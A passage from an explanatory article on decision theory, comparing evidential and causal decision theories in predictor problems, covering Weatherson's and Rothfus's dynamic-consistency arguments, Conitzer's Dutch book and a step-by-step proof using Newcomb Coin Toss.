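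On Gallow's causal theory, an option's value also depends on what would happen if the demon had predicted wrongly. The theory ranks "Up" higher after tails, so its followers always announce "Up" and the demon always guesses at random. They average (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127. Before the toss, the evidentialist also prefers this strategy, but she abandons it if she sees tails. At that point, she and Gallow's causalist agree about what each would have done after heads and what the demon would have predicted, so differences in their evidence can't explain their different choices.

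Weatherson doesn't conclude that EDT is false. Arntzenius's causal theory does no better than EDT here, since it also recommends "Down" after tails. And if the payoff of 400 were below 60, the evidentialist would average more than Gallow's causalist. That payoff arises only after heads, when both would announce "Up". Weatherson thinks it would be strange if the choice between the theories depended on that payoff, because they differ only in what they recommend after tails.

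None of these evidentialists is certain to lose money, but in 2015 Vincent Conitzer described a Dutch book against evidentialists. It uses a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman wakes more than once during an experiment and can't remember having woken before. The argument requires her to treat her choice on one awakening as evidence of what she would do on another, even when her information on the two occasions differs but is symmetrical.

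### A problem for theories in general

The failures of both theories suggest that the problem may not be peculiar to either. Rothfus (2018), in the talk *Evidence, Causality, and Sequential Choice*, used an example of Skyrms's to argue that evidentialists are hardly more consistent than causalists. Rothfus's later paper, *Dynamic consistency in the logic of decision* (2020), shows that EDT is dynamically consistent within a restricted class of problems but has a mixed record overall.

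*Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024), also by Rothfus, shows that under the epistemic assumptions that critics use against EDT and CDT, every decision theory that satisfies a pair of attractive postulates is also dynamically inconsistent. We must therefore give up one of the postulates, reject the assumptions, or accept that a rational agent can be dynamically inconsistent.

*Deference and Decision*, a forthcoming paper that PhilPeople also lists among Rothfus's work, proves a related result. Any theory that agrees with EDT and CDT whenever they agree with each other must violate at least one of two other principles. The first is that an agent should never assess her options using the value of events that her evidence rules out. The second is that if she knows what a better informed version of herself would do, she should do the same.

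Newcomb Coin Toss with a perfect predictor can be used to show how these principles conflict:

1. Before the agent sees the light, EDT and CDT both value taking the box for free at $1,000 and paying for it at −$2,000. Any theory that agrees with them whenever they agree must tell her to take it for free.
2. Now suppose she has seen the light. Since the predictor is never wrong, she can't pay for the box if he expected her to take it for free, or take it for free if he expected her to pay. By the principle about events she has ruled out, the value of these outcomes should make no difference to her choice.
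3. Imagine changing only those outcomes, so that she would gain $10,000 by paying when he didn't expect it, and lose $10,000 by taking the box for free when he didn't expect that. Paying now causally dominates taking the box for free, and it still has the higher news value. EDT and CDT both recommend paying, so the theory must recommend it too.
4. Because the changed outcomes should make no difference, the theory must also recommend paying with the original payoffs, whether the light is on or off.
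5. She therefore knows that a version of herself who had seen the light would pay. By the principle about better informed selves, she should pay without seeing it, which contradicts the first step.

The evidentialist avoids the contradiction by rejecting deference to her better informed self, which is why she will pay $2,000 to avoid becoming better informed. The causalist rejects the other principle, because she considers what she would get by proving the predictor wrong even when she is certain that he was right. Two-boxers already do this when they face a perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem, so they can accept the result without taking on a new commitment.

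Someone who wanted to keep both principles could look for a theory that sometimes departs from EDT and CDT even when they agree. If the boxes are transparent, for example, EDT and CDT each tell the agent to take both boxes once she has looked. A theory could instead tell her to follow the policy that would have been best before the prediction, and take one box whatever she sees. Weatherson says his argument doesn't apply to theories of this kind, such as the one Soares and Levinstein defend. He still doubts them, because he thinks they have trouble when a generally reliable predictor is known to have made a mistake. This happens when an agent who has resolved to take one box sees that it is empty. If she keeps to her policy, she leaves with nothing, although she can see $1,000 in the other box.
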